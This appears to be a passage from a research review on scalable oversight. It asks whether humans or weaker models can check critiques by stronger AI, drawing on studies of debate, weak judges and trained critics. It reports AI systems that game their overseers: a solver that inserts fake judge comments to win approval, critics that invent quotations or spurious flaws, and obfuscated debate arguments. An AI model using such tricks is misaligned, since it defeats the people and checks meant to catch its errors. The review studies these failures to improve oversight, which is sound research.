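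The guidance was also poor. Recchia and colleagues asked experts about the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and on average the experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would help a non-expert towards the right answer. These suggestions were not critiques in the sense used here, because GPT-4 suggested where to look without saying what was wrong. The experiment therefore tested finding flaws with hints. But a participant in an experiment with real critiques could uphold a false one in the same way, by treating "I found nothing against it" as support.

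Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In their study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, including factual questions, records of AI agents' actions and statements by models that might be deceptive. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Without help, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so accuracy would have been 78% if the correct answer had been chosen whenever either gave it.

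With one kind of help, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. With the other kind, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided tasks. But on items that the model got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy fell steeply:

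| Kind of help | Items the model got wrong: without help | With help | Items the model got right: change with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Divided tasks from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

In one dataset of action plans for AI agents, people recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans with help than without it. They recognised 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided tasks. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

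When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right answer in a test about deception by AI models, and 16% in one about values. Choosing at random would have worked better. Sonnet had already got these items wrong, and people probably found the wrong answers convincing for the same reasons. Still, they usually didn't recognise the right answer even with an argument for it in front of them, as in the experiments on groups where a correct member failed to persuade the rest.

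Neither kind of help included a critic assigned to attack the model's answer. In one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mainly reviewing its work. The study is therefore strong evidence about the effect of showing people a model's answers with reasons, but weaker evidence about the effect of critiques. People might do considerably better if they heard a specific objection to the leading answer.

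### Evidence without a verdict

The study with the most encouraging result is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and they did best when the AI did not give its verdict. The test had 1,918 sentences with carefully established labels. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

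Jain and colleagues had the AI fact-checker judge each sentence up to fifty times and used the share of its verdicts that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was high and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

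The researchers then tried ten forms of help for the people judging the uncertain sentences. Some forms showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and people relied on these too much. Another showed only the search results and quotations the AI had selected. That helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If the division of sentences stayed the same, accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones must have risen from 71% to about 85%.

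A judge who compares a sentence with a quotation from a reliable source is checking the sentence, much as the "/safedir" judge checks the code by opening Python's manual. The AI's verdict would add nothing to that check and could discourage the judge from making it. This suggests that a critic should first show the line of code and the page of the manual, and perhaps withhold its conclusion until the judge has looked at them.

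The result gives only limited support for critiques. The people were deciding whether a sentence was accurate, and no critic had told them which part was wrong. They also relied on the AI to choose the evidence, and this AI wasn't trying to mislead them. A dishonest critic could quote a source accurately but leave out the next paragraph. As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that included the AI's opinion made their judgments worse. The evidence may have stopped helping because they had learned to find it themselves.

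### An experiment that would measure confirmation

A direct test would start with answers whose flaws are known independently of the judges and the critic, such as programs that fail hidden tests or documents with planted errors. Each flawed answer would get a true critique. Sound answers would get false critiques of the same length and tone, preferably written by a model trained to persuade people. Some flawed answers should get false critiques too, because otherwise a judge who only senses that an answer is bad would seem to be confirming the critique.

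The judges must be people who can't find the flaw alone. Each would first review the answer without help, under a generous time limit. The experimenters would then drop every case in which the judge found the flaw. In the remaining cases, which are the ones that matter for oversight, a judge who missed the flaw has to decide whether a critic is right about it.

Judges would then see different amounts of material:

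| What the judge sees | What the judge can go by |
|---|---|
| The critique alone, without the answer | Tone, detail and general plausibility |
| The answer with the place marked, but no reason | The judge's own reading of that place |
| The answer and the critique | Whether the critique fits the answer |
| The answer, the critique, manuals and a way to run code | Facts that neither the answer nor the critique contains |

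A different group of judges should get each version, because anyone who had already reviewed the answer would remember some of it when reading the critique alone. The group that sees only the critique would skip the unaided review. In every version, the judges would uphold the critique, reject it or call it unresolved. The experimenters would report the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, because the chance that an upheld critique is true depends on both.

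Suppose that judges who see only the critique uphold 70% of true critiques and 50% of false ones, which means they can partly tell them apart by how they sound. If judges who also have the answer and the tools uphold 85% of true critiques and 20% of false ones, most of their success comes from checking. If they still uphold 70% and 50%, the answer and the tools have made no difference, and they are judging critiques by how they sound. None of the experiments above included a group that saw only the critique, so they can't show how much of the judges' success came from checking.

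The judges should also know that half of the critiques are false, which gives them more reason to check each one. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that the model was usually right, and some used that as their reason for agreeing with it.

After each verdict, the judge would say what they had checked and then judge two new cases that depend on the same point, without a critique. Someone who had upheld the symlink complaint about "/safedir" might get one function that uses `abspath` and another that uses `realpath`. A judge who gets both right has probably understood the complaint, but one who fails may still have confirmed it, for example by running the attack and seeing the password file. The experimenters would therefore also need the judge's account of what they checked.

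Such an experiment is quite feasible. With 200 true and 200 false critiques in each condition, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about five percentage points, or somewhat more because verdicts from the same person tend to be similar. If each judgement took an hour, including the unaided attempt, four conditions would take about 1,600 hours, plus some time to replace the dropped cases. Jain and colleagues recruited people for 800 hours of rating just to measure their unaided performance.

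## What happened when weaker models judged critiques of stronger ones

Human judges are slow and expensive, and nobody can yet test how well they supervise an AI system that surpasses people at everything. Researchers therefore often have a weak language model judge a stronger one on tasks where the researchers know the right answers. They hope that whatever helps the weak model will also help people supervise superhuman systems. A model can give thousands of verdicts in a day, and researchers can repeat an experiment with a better or worse judge, which is hard to do with people.

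A weak model isn't much like an untrained person, though. GPT-3.5 makes many mistakes in mathematics, but its training text included the vocabulary of every branch. A layperson may have to learn what the words in a critique mean first, so a weak model may find critiques easier to follow than people would. But weak and strong models often learn from similar text, sometimes at the same company, so a weak judge may accept a wrong argument because of the same misconception that led the strong model to write it. Kenton and colleagues warn that the gap between a person and a superhuman system may cause different kinds of failure from the gap between two similar models. They add that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, and for that purpose a weak model is a much better stand-in.

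Researchers need the right answers to score the judge, but they can also use those answers to see which instructions or word limits work. Someone supervising work that nobody understands wouldn't have the answers, so they couldn't tune the judge this way.

### Eight models and 618 critiques

To try out their benchmark, Marro and colleagues had eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models answered each of the 352 questions, which gave 2,464 answers. The model that wrote the question then accepted each answer or wrote a critique of it, and the two models could argue for up to five turns each. The six other models voted on whether the critique was valid. If they disagreed, a person decided, which took about 90 hours in total.

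Marro and colleagues then used each model in turn as the adjudicator and ranked the eight models again. With GPT-3.5 as adjudicator, the ranking was the same as with human adjudicators. With each of the others, the rank correlation with the human-adjudicated ranking (ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical) was at least 0.98. At most one pair of neighbouring models had therefore swapped places. Marro and colleagues conclude that even the weak models can adjudicate "very reliably".

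The rankings are poor evidence for that conclusion. After the team dropped defective questions, 1,897 results remained. In 78 a model failed to answer, and in 1,201 the critic accepted the answer, so only 618 involved a critique. The published totals of wins and losses imply that the final verdict upheld 593 of these critiques and rejected 25. An adjudicator that upheld every critique without reading it would have agreed with 96% of these verdicts. It would have changed only 25 of the 1,897 results, which is probably too few to change most models' ranks, since the share of correct answers ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest.

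People also saw very few of the critiques. The model judges unanimously upheld 566 and unanimously rejected 10, which left 44 for people. (These add up to 620, two more than the reported number of critiques.)

Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4, a stronger model, as a substitute for the truth. By its standard GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with its verdict on 95.3% of critiques. This looks like striking evidence that checking an error is easier than avoiding one. The same table also gives an F1 score, a measure of agreement that leaves out the cases where both models say no. If two models agree on a share $a$ of the cases and never both say no, the F1 score is

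$$\frac{2a}{1+a}.$$

For $a=0.953$ the formula gives 0.976, exactly the score that Marro and colleagues report for GPT-3.5. Allowing for rounding, both models could have said no in at most about 3% of cases. Nearly all the agreement was therefore on "yes" verdicts, so it is very little evidence of whether GPT-3.5 can reject a false critique. Most of the other models' scores also fit the formula.

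In one published example, GPT-3.5 rejected a correct critique. An answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, the trace norm and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. The critic pointed this out, and the answering model admitted it. GPT-3.5 wrote that the answering model had acknowledged its inaccuracies, but still ruled the critique incorrect, with a confidence of four out of five. The other five judges upheld the critique.

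The judges may not have needed any mathematics to do so, because their instructions told them to treat a concession as confirming the critique. That rule is sensible if models concede only real mistakes, but Kim and Khashabi found that a model can also give up a right answer when another model simply contradicts it.

The setup also made false critiques rarer than they might be elsewhere. Critics could check and revise each critique up to five times before submitting it, and nobody had trained them to win. A critique that combined a real flaw with an invented one counted as upheld. The same judges might have done much worse with a critic that had learned to mislead.

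The human adjudicators were not weak judges either. They all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. When an adjudicator had low confidence in a verdict, a second person reviewed it. These are good ways to get reliable verdicts, but they mean the adjudicators can't stand in for untrained judges.

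GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 160 pairs contradicted each other, so the critics had missed an error in at least one answer in each of those pairs. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% in pairs by two of the four strongest models. The low rate among the strongest models is encouraging, but this comparison can't detect a mistake that both models make.

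### Judges that ended up as accurate as their critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested judges on a more balanced mix of right and wrong answers. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The same model then acted as critic and said whether the solution was right and why, and a weaker model gave the final verdict. Hidden tests for the programming problems and known solutions for the puzzles showed which answers were right.

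The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge and critic got wrong. "Judge alone" means the judge saw the problem and the solution but no critique.

| Judge, and the stronger model it judged | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after reading the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, judging Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, judging Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | 24 | 9 | 9 |
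| Claude Opus 4.5, judging Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | 37 | 22 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20B, judging gpt-oss-120B (code) | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B, judging Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 25 | 24 | 23 |

In the first three rows, the critic was much more accurate than the judge, and the critique helped the judge a great deal. In the last two, the critic was at best slightly more accurate than the judge, and the critique made no significant difference. A stronger model was not always a useful critic, since gpt-oss-120B solved more problems than gpt-oss-20B but was slightly worse at telling whether its own solutions were right.

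In every row the judge scored within about two points of the critic. A judge that ignored the solution and copied the critic's verdict would produce the same pattern. The kinds of error also match. In the three coding experiments, the critics objected to a correct solution in 3.5%, 3.0% and 10.7% of all cases, and the judges who read the critiques rejected one in 3.4%, 3.2% and 11.4%. If these were the same solutions, the judges upheld nearly every false critique they saw. They could also have been different solutions, because the judges rejected slightly more correct solutions when they had no critique.

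The published tables don't settle this, but someone could settle it using the stored outputs the researchers released. The coding experiments contain roughly 550 true objections and 170 false ones. Counting how many of each the judges upheld would give hit and false-alarm rates for three judges of different strength. None of the studies in this section reports those rates.

As another test of whether the judges were checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or trying a new input. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the first three rows did so at least 97% of the time after reading a critique. For the other two judges, having a critique lowered the share, from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. No person verified these labels, but they would have to be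 very wrong to explain drops this large. With only five pairings, we can't tell whether the last two judges failed because they stopped checking or because the critiques they read weren't useful.

In one transcript, the judge confirmed a critique by testing the program. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a requested total. The program used the number of points as its lower limit for this total. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is higher. With three points, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, from a root with two branches, so no tree has a total of 3 or 4. When the judge saw no critique, it tried only the examples from the problem and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After seeing the critique, it worked through an input of its own, found that the program failed, and rejected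 it.

In another transcript, the judge failed to make a much easier check. The critic pointed out that the program failed on an input of 0, for which the right output was 1. The program was only a few lines long, and it printed 4. But the judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table that included a special rule for 0 that wasn't in the program, and ruled the program correct with 99% confidence. The critic had wrongly said that the program printed 0, which made the judge's job a little harder, but anyone who followed the code for that one input would still have seen that the output was wrong.

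False critiques were much rarer for the visual puzzles, where critics wrongly objected in at most 1.7% of cases. The researchers suggest this is because an invented rule has to fit several worked examples, while an invented account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that isn't running it. In one such account, the critic left out a line that updates a counter and concluded that correct code gave the wrong output. When the solver pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated its account.

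The researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. Without a critique, the stronger judge scored 0.80 and the weaker one 0.66, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions and has a maximum of 1. With a critique, both scored 0.85. Either the weaker judge can use a critique as well as the stronger one, which would be very good news for the critic plan, or both judges adopted the critic's verdict. The weaker judge's low score without a critique was also partly due to its instructions, since simpler ones raised it to 0.75.

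### Training a critic to tell the judge the truth

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematical problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge its solutions. In one version, they trained the model only to solve problems and rewarded it when the judge accepted its answer. In the other, they also trained it to write critiques and rewarded it for a critique when the judge rejected the solution.

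Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or the critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy held up, peaking at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards.

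The critic clearly helped the training, but it is harder to tell whether the judge was confirming its critiques. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which the judge could look for in the solution, but it also learned to quibble about wording. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the critic kept the judge reliable.

In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on the question, Kenton and colleagues stopped training the solver and trained only the critic, using an answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. So a model that could learn to recognise wrong answers still had trouble learning to convince a weaker judge that they were wrong.

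Kenton and colleagues think that persuading a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. If that holds in general, training would tend to favour tricks over good explanations, which is a problem for the critic plan. The evidence is still thin, because the rewards in the two versions of the experiment are not directly comparable, and the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change for the critic to learn from. Kenton and colleagues did not investigate which.

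The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right, which is harder than confirming a flaw because a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. Even after confirming the bad step, the judge might have had to solve the problem. Asking the judge only whether the step is wrong would be a fairer test of the critic plan.

Letting the solver reply helped when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to fool this judge with invented quotations. When the solver could answer the critique, the judge became more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no reply. Once the solver denies having written a quotation, the judge can easily check by searching the solution for it. However, the solver also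 learned to argue badly, using capital letters and making accusations.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, replies rarely changed the outcome. In the three experiments where the critique helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without further argument at least 94% of the time. The critics had not been trained to persuade the judge, so they probably used fewer tricks that replies could expose. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar training experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

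The gap between the models was modest. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the solver initially solved slightly fewer. A person judging a superhuman mathematician might not be able to solve any of the problems.

### A model that marks critiques

All of these judges were ordinary models with no training for the job, but Shao and colleagues trained a model to check their proof critic's reports. This checker scores each critique 0, 0.5 or 1, the same scale the critic uses to grade proofs.

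If $s$ is the expert's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the critic's grade, and $m$ is the mark for the critique, then a critic that follows the required format earns

$$(1-|s'-s|)\times m.$$

Suppose an expert scores a proof 0.5. A critic that also scores it 0.5 but invents the flaw gets a reward of $1\times0=0$. A critic that reports a real flaw but scores the proof 0 gets half the full reward if its critique earns full marks.

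Shao and colleagues later used the same idea to grade new proofs without people. The critic examines each proof several times, and the model checks each report of a flaw several times. A report stands if most checks confirm it. If enough reports with the lowest grade stand, the proof gets that grade. If no reported flaw stands, the proof gets full marks. Any other proof is discarded or goes to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

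Mathematicians graded the final results. The finished model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proof for each problem it fully solved had passed 64 checks by the model. This is good evidence that passing the checks was a sign of correctness on problems of this kind. But if the critic misses the same flaw every time, the procedure gives the flawed proof full marks, and the next version of the critic is trained on that wrong score.

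In Shao and colleagues' work, one trained model ended up writing proofs, criticising them and checking the criticisms, so the judge was not weaker than the critic. Their results therefore don't show how much less ability it takes to judge a reported flaw than to find one. To find out, they would have to train smaller and smaller models to judge the same critiques.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

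A judge may correctly reject an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. To detect this, researchers need answers whose flaws experts have already described. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five sets of such answers, on subjects including medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the invented language Lojban. The science set has 191 correct solutions to graduate-level questions and 191 flawed ones with the first error marked.

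This makes it possible to test separately whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can name the flaw the expert found. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at saying what was wrong with them.

The programming set is the closest to the critic plan. Each item has a problem, a program and an argument about whether the program is correct, and the judge has to assess the argument. Recchia and colleagues tested both skilled programmers and models:

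| Task | Programmers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the argument reaches the right conclusion (F1 score) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Say what is wrong with a bad argument | 60% | 77% |
| Say what is wrong with an argument that reaches the right conclusion for bad reasons | 26% | 40% |

A judge can do the first task by working out whether the program is correct and ignoring the argument. This doesn't help in the last task, because the conclusion is always right. Both the programmers and the models usually failed to identify the problem with the argument on that task. A judge who can see that a program fails may therefore uphold a critique that blames the wrong line, and a developer who trusts the verdict will change that line even though it was correct.

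The low scores may exaggerate the problem. Skilled programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so some answers counted as failures may have been reasonable but different from the one on record. Recchia and colleagues also used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw. The best models in the study date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

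Older models are still useful as weak judges. Recchia and colleagues suggest experiments in which a weak model judges the work of a better but imperfect one, with the experts' annotations as the standard. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model on several tasks, so it would suit the role of judge. A researcher could show it true critiques based on the annotations alongside false ones, then repeat the test with stronger judges and see how the hit rate and false-alarm rate change. Many of the flaws were planted, though, and Recchia and colleagues caution that they may differ from the errors a deceptive model would make.

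## Splitting a hard critique into steps the judge can check

A critique that is too hard for the judge to check may still consist of steps the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting two AI systems argue until they disagree about only one step. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

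### A claim divided three times

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over a count of prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that three of the eight odd numbers from 1001 to 1015 are prime, but only two are. Bob says she is wrong, so she has to divide her claim into parts, and he chooses which part to dispute.

| Alice's claim | How she divides it | What Bob disputes |
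|---|---|---|
| Three primes from 1001 to 1015 | One from 1001 to 1007, two from 1009 to 1015 | 1001 to 1007 |
| One prime from 1001 to 1007 | None in 1001 and 1003, one in 1005 and 1007 | 1005 and 1007 |
| One prime in 1005 and 1007 | 1005 isn't prime, 1007 is | 1007 |

Bob then says that 1007 is 19 × 53, which the judge can check by multiplying. If Alice's claim had covered a million numbers, halving the set twenty times would have been enough.

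For this to work, Bob has to know which part is wrong, and the judge has to understand the claims at every step. The judge also has to check that the parts together imply the whole claim, because otherwise the whole could be false even if every part were true. Here that means checking that 1 + 2 = 3 and that the two ranges cover all eight numbers.

The judge never checks the numbers from 1009 to 1015, and accepts Alice's count for them because Bob didn't dispute it. So the judge confirms one multiplication and a few sums, and takes the rest on trust. This is better than trusting a single critic, because Bob wants to win and gains by exposing any mistake he can see. It fails if Alice and Bob both miss the same mistake.

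*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. A reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes what one library function does. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code. But the version number shows a bug only if the earlier steps hold, and all the judge knows about those steps is that neither side disputed them.

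It is harder to check that smaller claims together prove a larger one than to check that numbers add up to a total. Suppose Alice defends the version of the "/safedir" function that uses `commonpath`. She divides "it refuses every file outside the folder" into "it refuses paths that climb out with '..'" and "it refuses folders with similar names". Both parts are true, and the judge can test them, but the whole is false because of symlinks. A judge who has never heard of symlinks won't notice that a part is missing.

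Bob then has to attack the division. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lets a debater dispute whether the parts support the conclusion, and that question becomes the next one to debate. Bob can say that symlinks are a third way out of the folder, and the debate moves to Python's manual. The judge still needs Bob to raise the point, but can then check it.

A judge can check some inferences without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate that narrows from a proof thousands of pages long to one inference. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can replace them with letters: F is the L of a G, there is only one G, and each G has only one L, so there is only one F. Alice loses if she accepts the premises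 but rejects the conclusion.

They rightly expect the example to leave readers uneasy. Mathematicians call left adjoints unique only "up to isomorphism", meaning that there can be many with the same structure. A judge who takes "unique" to mean "exactly one" will draw too strong a conclusion, and substituting letters won't reveal the mistake. The dispute over Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12 was also partly about whether to treat matching objects as the same, and a week of discussion among experts didn't settle it.

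### Arguments that both sides know are wrong

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half to dispute, but Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that honest debaters often don't know where to object. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could usually build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can identify the faulty step.

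Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. Fast tests prove that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose Alice says that it is prime and divides her claim into "it has no factor below X" and "it has no factor above X", for some well-chosen X. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked, and after a few rounds he is almost certainly disputing a range that has no factor in it, so the halving that exposed the mistake about 1007 fails to expose Alice's lie.

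A dishonest debater can follow the general recipe without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They assume the claim and use it to support their answer, then repeat this with another claim. After enough rounds they are probably relying on several false claims, but they can't tell which ones.

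An honest argument can look much the same, because small chances of error at each step add up. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is as follows.

| Chance that a given step is wrong | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

A judge who is 99% sure of each of a hundred steps should still think that the argument is probably wrong somewhere. In two of the honest physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano had about 30 steps after writing out less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

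Spot checks barely help. If one step in a thousand is wrong, ten random checks will miss it 99% of the time. A judge who initially saw a 50% chance that the argument had such a flaw would still put the chance at 49.7% after ten clean checks.

One reply is that some arguments are easier to search for mistakes than others. The proof behind the primality test is short and well understood, so if nobody can find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. But failing to find the factors of RSA-2048 is little evidence that it has none. Barnes and Christiano accept this reply for RSA-2048, but they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. As far as they could tell, these looked just like honest ones.

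Experts may also be unable to meet a requirement that seems reasonable, which is to give the argument that actually convinced them. If they were convinced by an instinct that comes from seeing many cases, they would have to construct a different argument for a layperson. As with the radiologist, dividing the argument into steps doesn't give the judge that experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers for which they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check to the same standard.

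Formal proofs avoid this problem because software checks every step, so nobody has to find the bad one. The problem remains for arguments that people can't yet write in Lean, including most arguments about medicine, policy and what a large program will do in practice.

The honest side could also write out the whole argument in advance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debaters must write out everything a person would need to judge the argument. For software, this would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

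### An opponent who only gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in their 2025 paper with prover–estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that the judge can decide. Along the way, Alice earns a reward if she named the right direction, and the reward grows with Bob's error.

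Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts. Exactly one part is false, but nobody knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true and adds that they can't all be true. Alice picks one and says his figure is too low. She is probably right, but he was off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little. If she does the same at the next division, he will be off by about one point. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because Bob loses very little by admitting he is unsure.

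The new rules make things harder for an honest Alice. If she gives a sound argument with a hundred steps, Bob can put each step at 99% and claim that exactly one is wrong. He is then off by just one point on every step, but he has denied the whole conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption they call *stability*, which is that small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must satisfy

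$$P(\text{conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

for some modest number $\rho$, however the errors are related to each other.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If 200 of 300 studies did, the majority disappears only if at least 50 of those 200 are wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 50 are wrong is at most 4%, so $\rho$ is 4. For the hundred-step argument, a 1% doubt about each step is compatible with certainty that some step is wrong, so $\rho$ is 100.

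Only an honest Alice needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can win on average against a dishonest Alice even when the argument isn't stable. But the rules reject a true claim if all the arguments for it are fragile. The researchers suggest that future rules might require Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where the conclusion depends on every step, and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

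That is a sensible division of labour, but many claims about safety belong to neither group. The "/safedir" function is safe only if it blocks every way out of the folder, so one missed route makes it unsafe, just as one wrong step breaks a proof. Yet much of the evidence for its safety comes from tests and manuals. An honest programmer could add overlapping protections so that one mistake wouldn't make the function unsafe. This would make the argument more stable and improve the program.

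The theorem also doesn't provide a usable estimator. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the right answers, which nobody has for hard questions. So it shows that a good Bob exists, but not whether training would find him. The bound on his computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. The first version of the paper also defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three theorists who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

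A dishonest prover can lose under these rules without anyone locating a flaw. The judge confirms at most one small claim at the bottom of each debate, and the prover loses by earning a low average reward over many debates. Prover–estimator debate is therefore better seen as an alternative to the critic plan than as a way to make critiques easier to confirm.

### Flaws with no single location

Some flaws aren't in any one step, however finely the debaters divide the answer. The simplest case is a conflict between two places, such as the two meanings of `float_t` in Akesson's warhead program. A 1,000-line program has about 500,000 pairs of lines, so a critic who names the right pair saves the judge a lot of work. The judge still has to read both places and know why they conflict, but the critique is fairly short.

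Other bugs are spread across many parts of a program. Suppose forty functions in an accounting program each round down by a fraction of a cent, and the yearly total comes out wrong. None of these roundings is a mistake by itself. A critic can prove the failure by running the program on accounts with a known total, and the judge can confirm it without knowing which lines to change. If there is no such test, the critic has to argue that the forty small effects add up, and the judge has to check most of them.

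Omissions are hard to check for a different reason. Most of the critiques that Saunders and colleagues collected from their model were about omissions from a summary. The judge could confirm an omission by finding the point in the passage and then reading the summary, which was only a few sentences long. But if a research plan leaves out a risk, that risk may not be in any document the judge has. The critic can name it, but the judge still needs knowledge of the field to decide whether it is serious enough to belong in the plan.

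An answer can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Barnes and Christiano saw this in their debates, so they made a rule that debaters may dispute whether the parts support the conclusion. The rule lets the honest side raise the problem, but the judge must then weigh the answer as a whole, which dividing it was supposed to avoid.

The hardest case for any form of debate is a critic that can tell an answer is bad but can't say why. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. Their model writes two answers to the same question, and they choose the better answer by two methods. The first, which they call discrimination, uses the model's own estimate of whether each answer has a flaw. In the second, the model critiques each answer, a person rates how serious each valid critique is, and they choose the answer with the less serious critique. The *discriminator–critique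 gap* is how much better the chosen answers are under the first method than under the second.

In 2022 the gap was positive for summaries, so the model's estimates reflected problems that its critiques didn't convey. The gap stayed about the same as the models grew, although larger models wrote better critiques. Among the artificial tasks, it was positive for 3-SAT but negative for addition and reading questions, where the critiques worked better than the estimates.

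A positive gap doesn't prove that the model had a reason it failed to express. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and guess that the summary was bad without noticing any particular error. Nobody could turn that guess into a critique of the summary. The measurement also depended on people's judgements of the summaries, and people missed many flaws.

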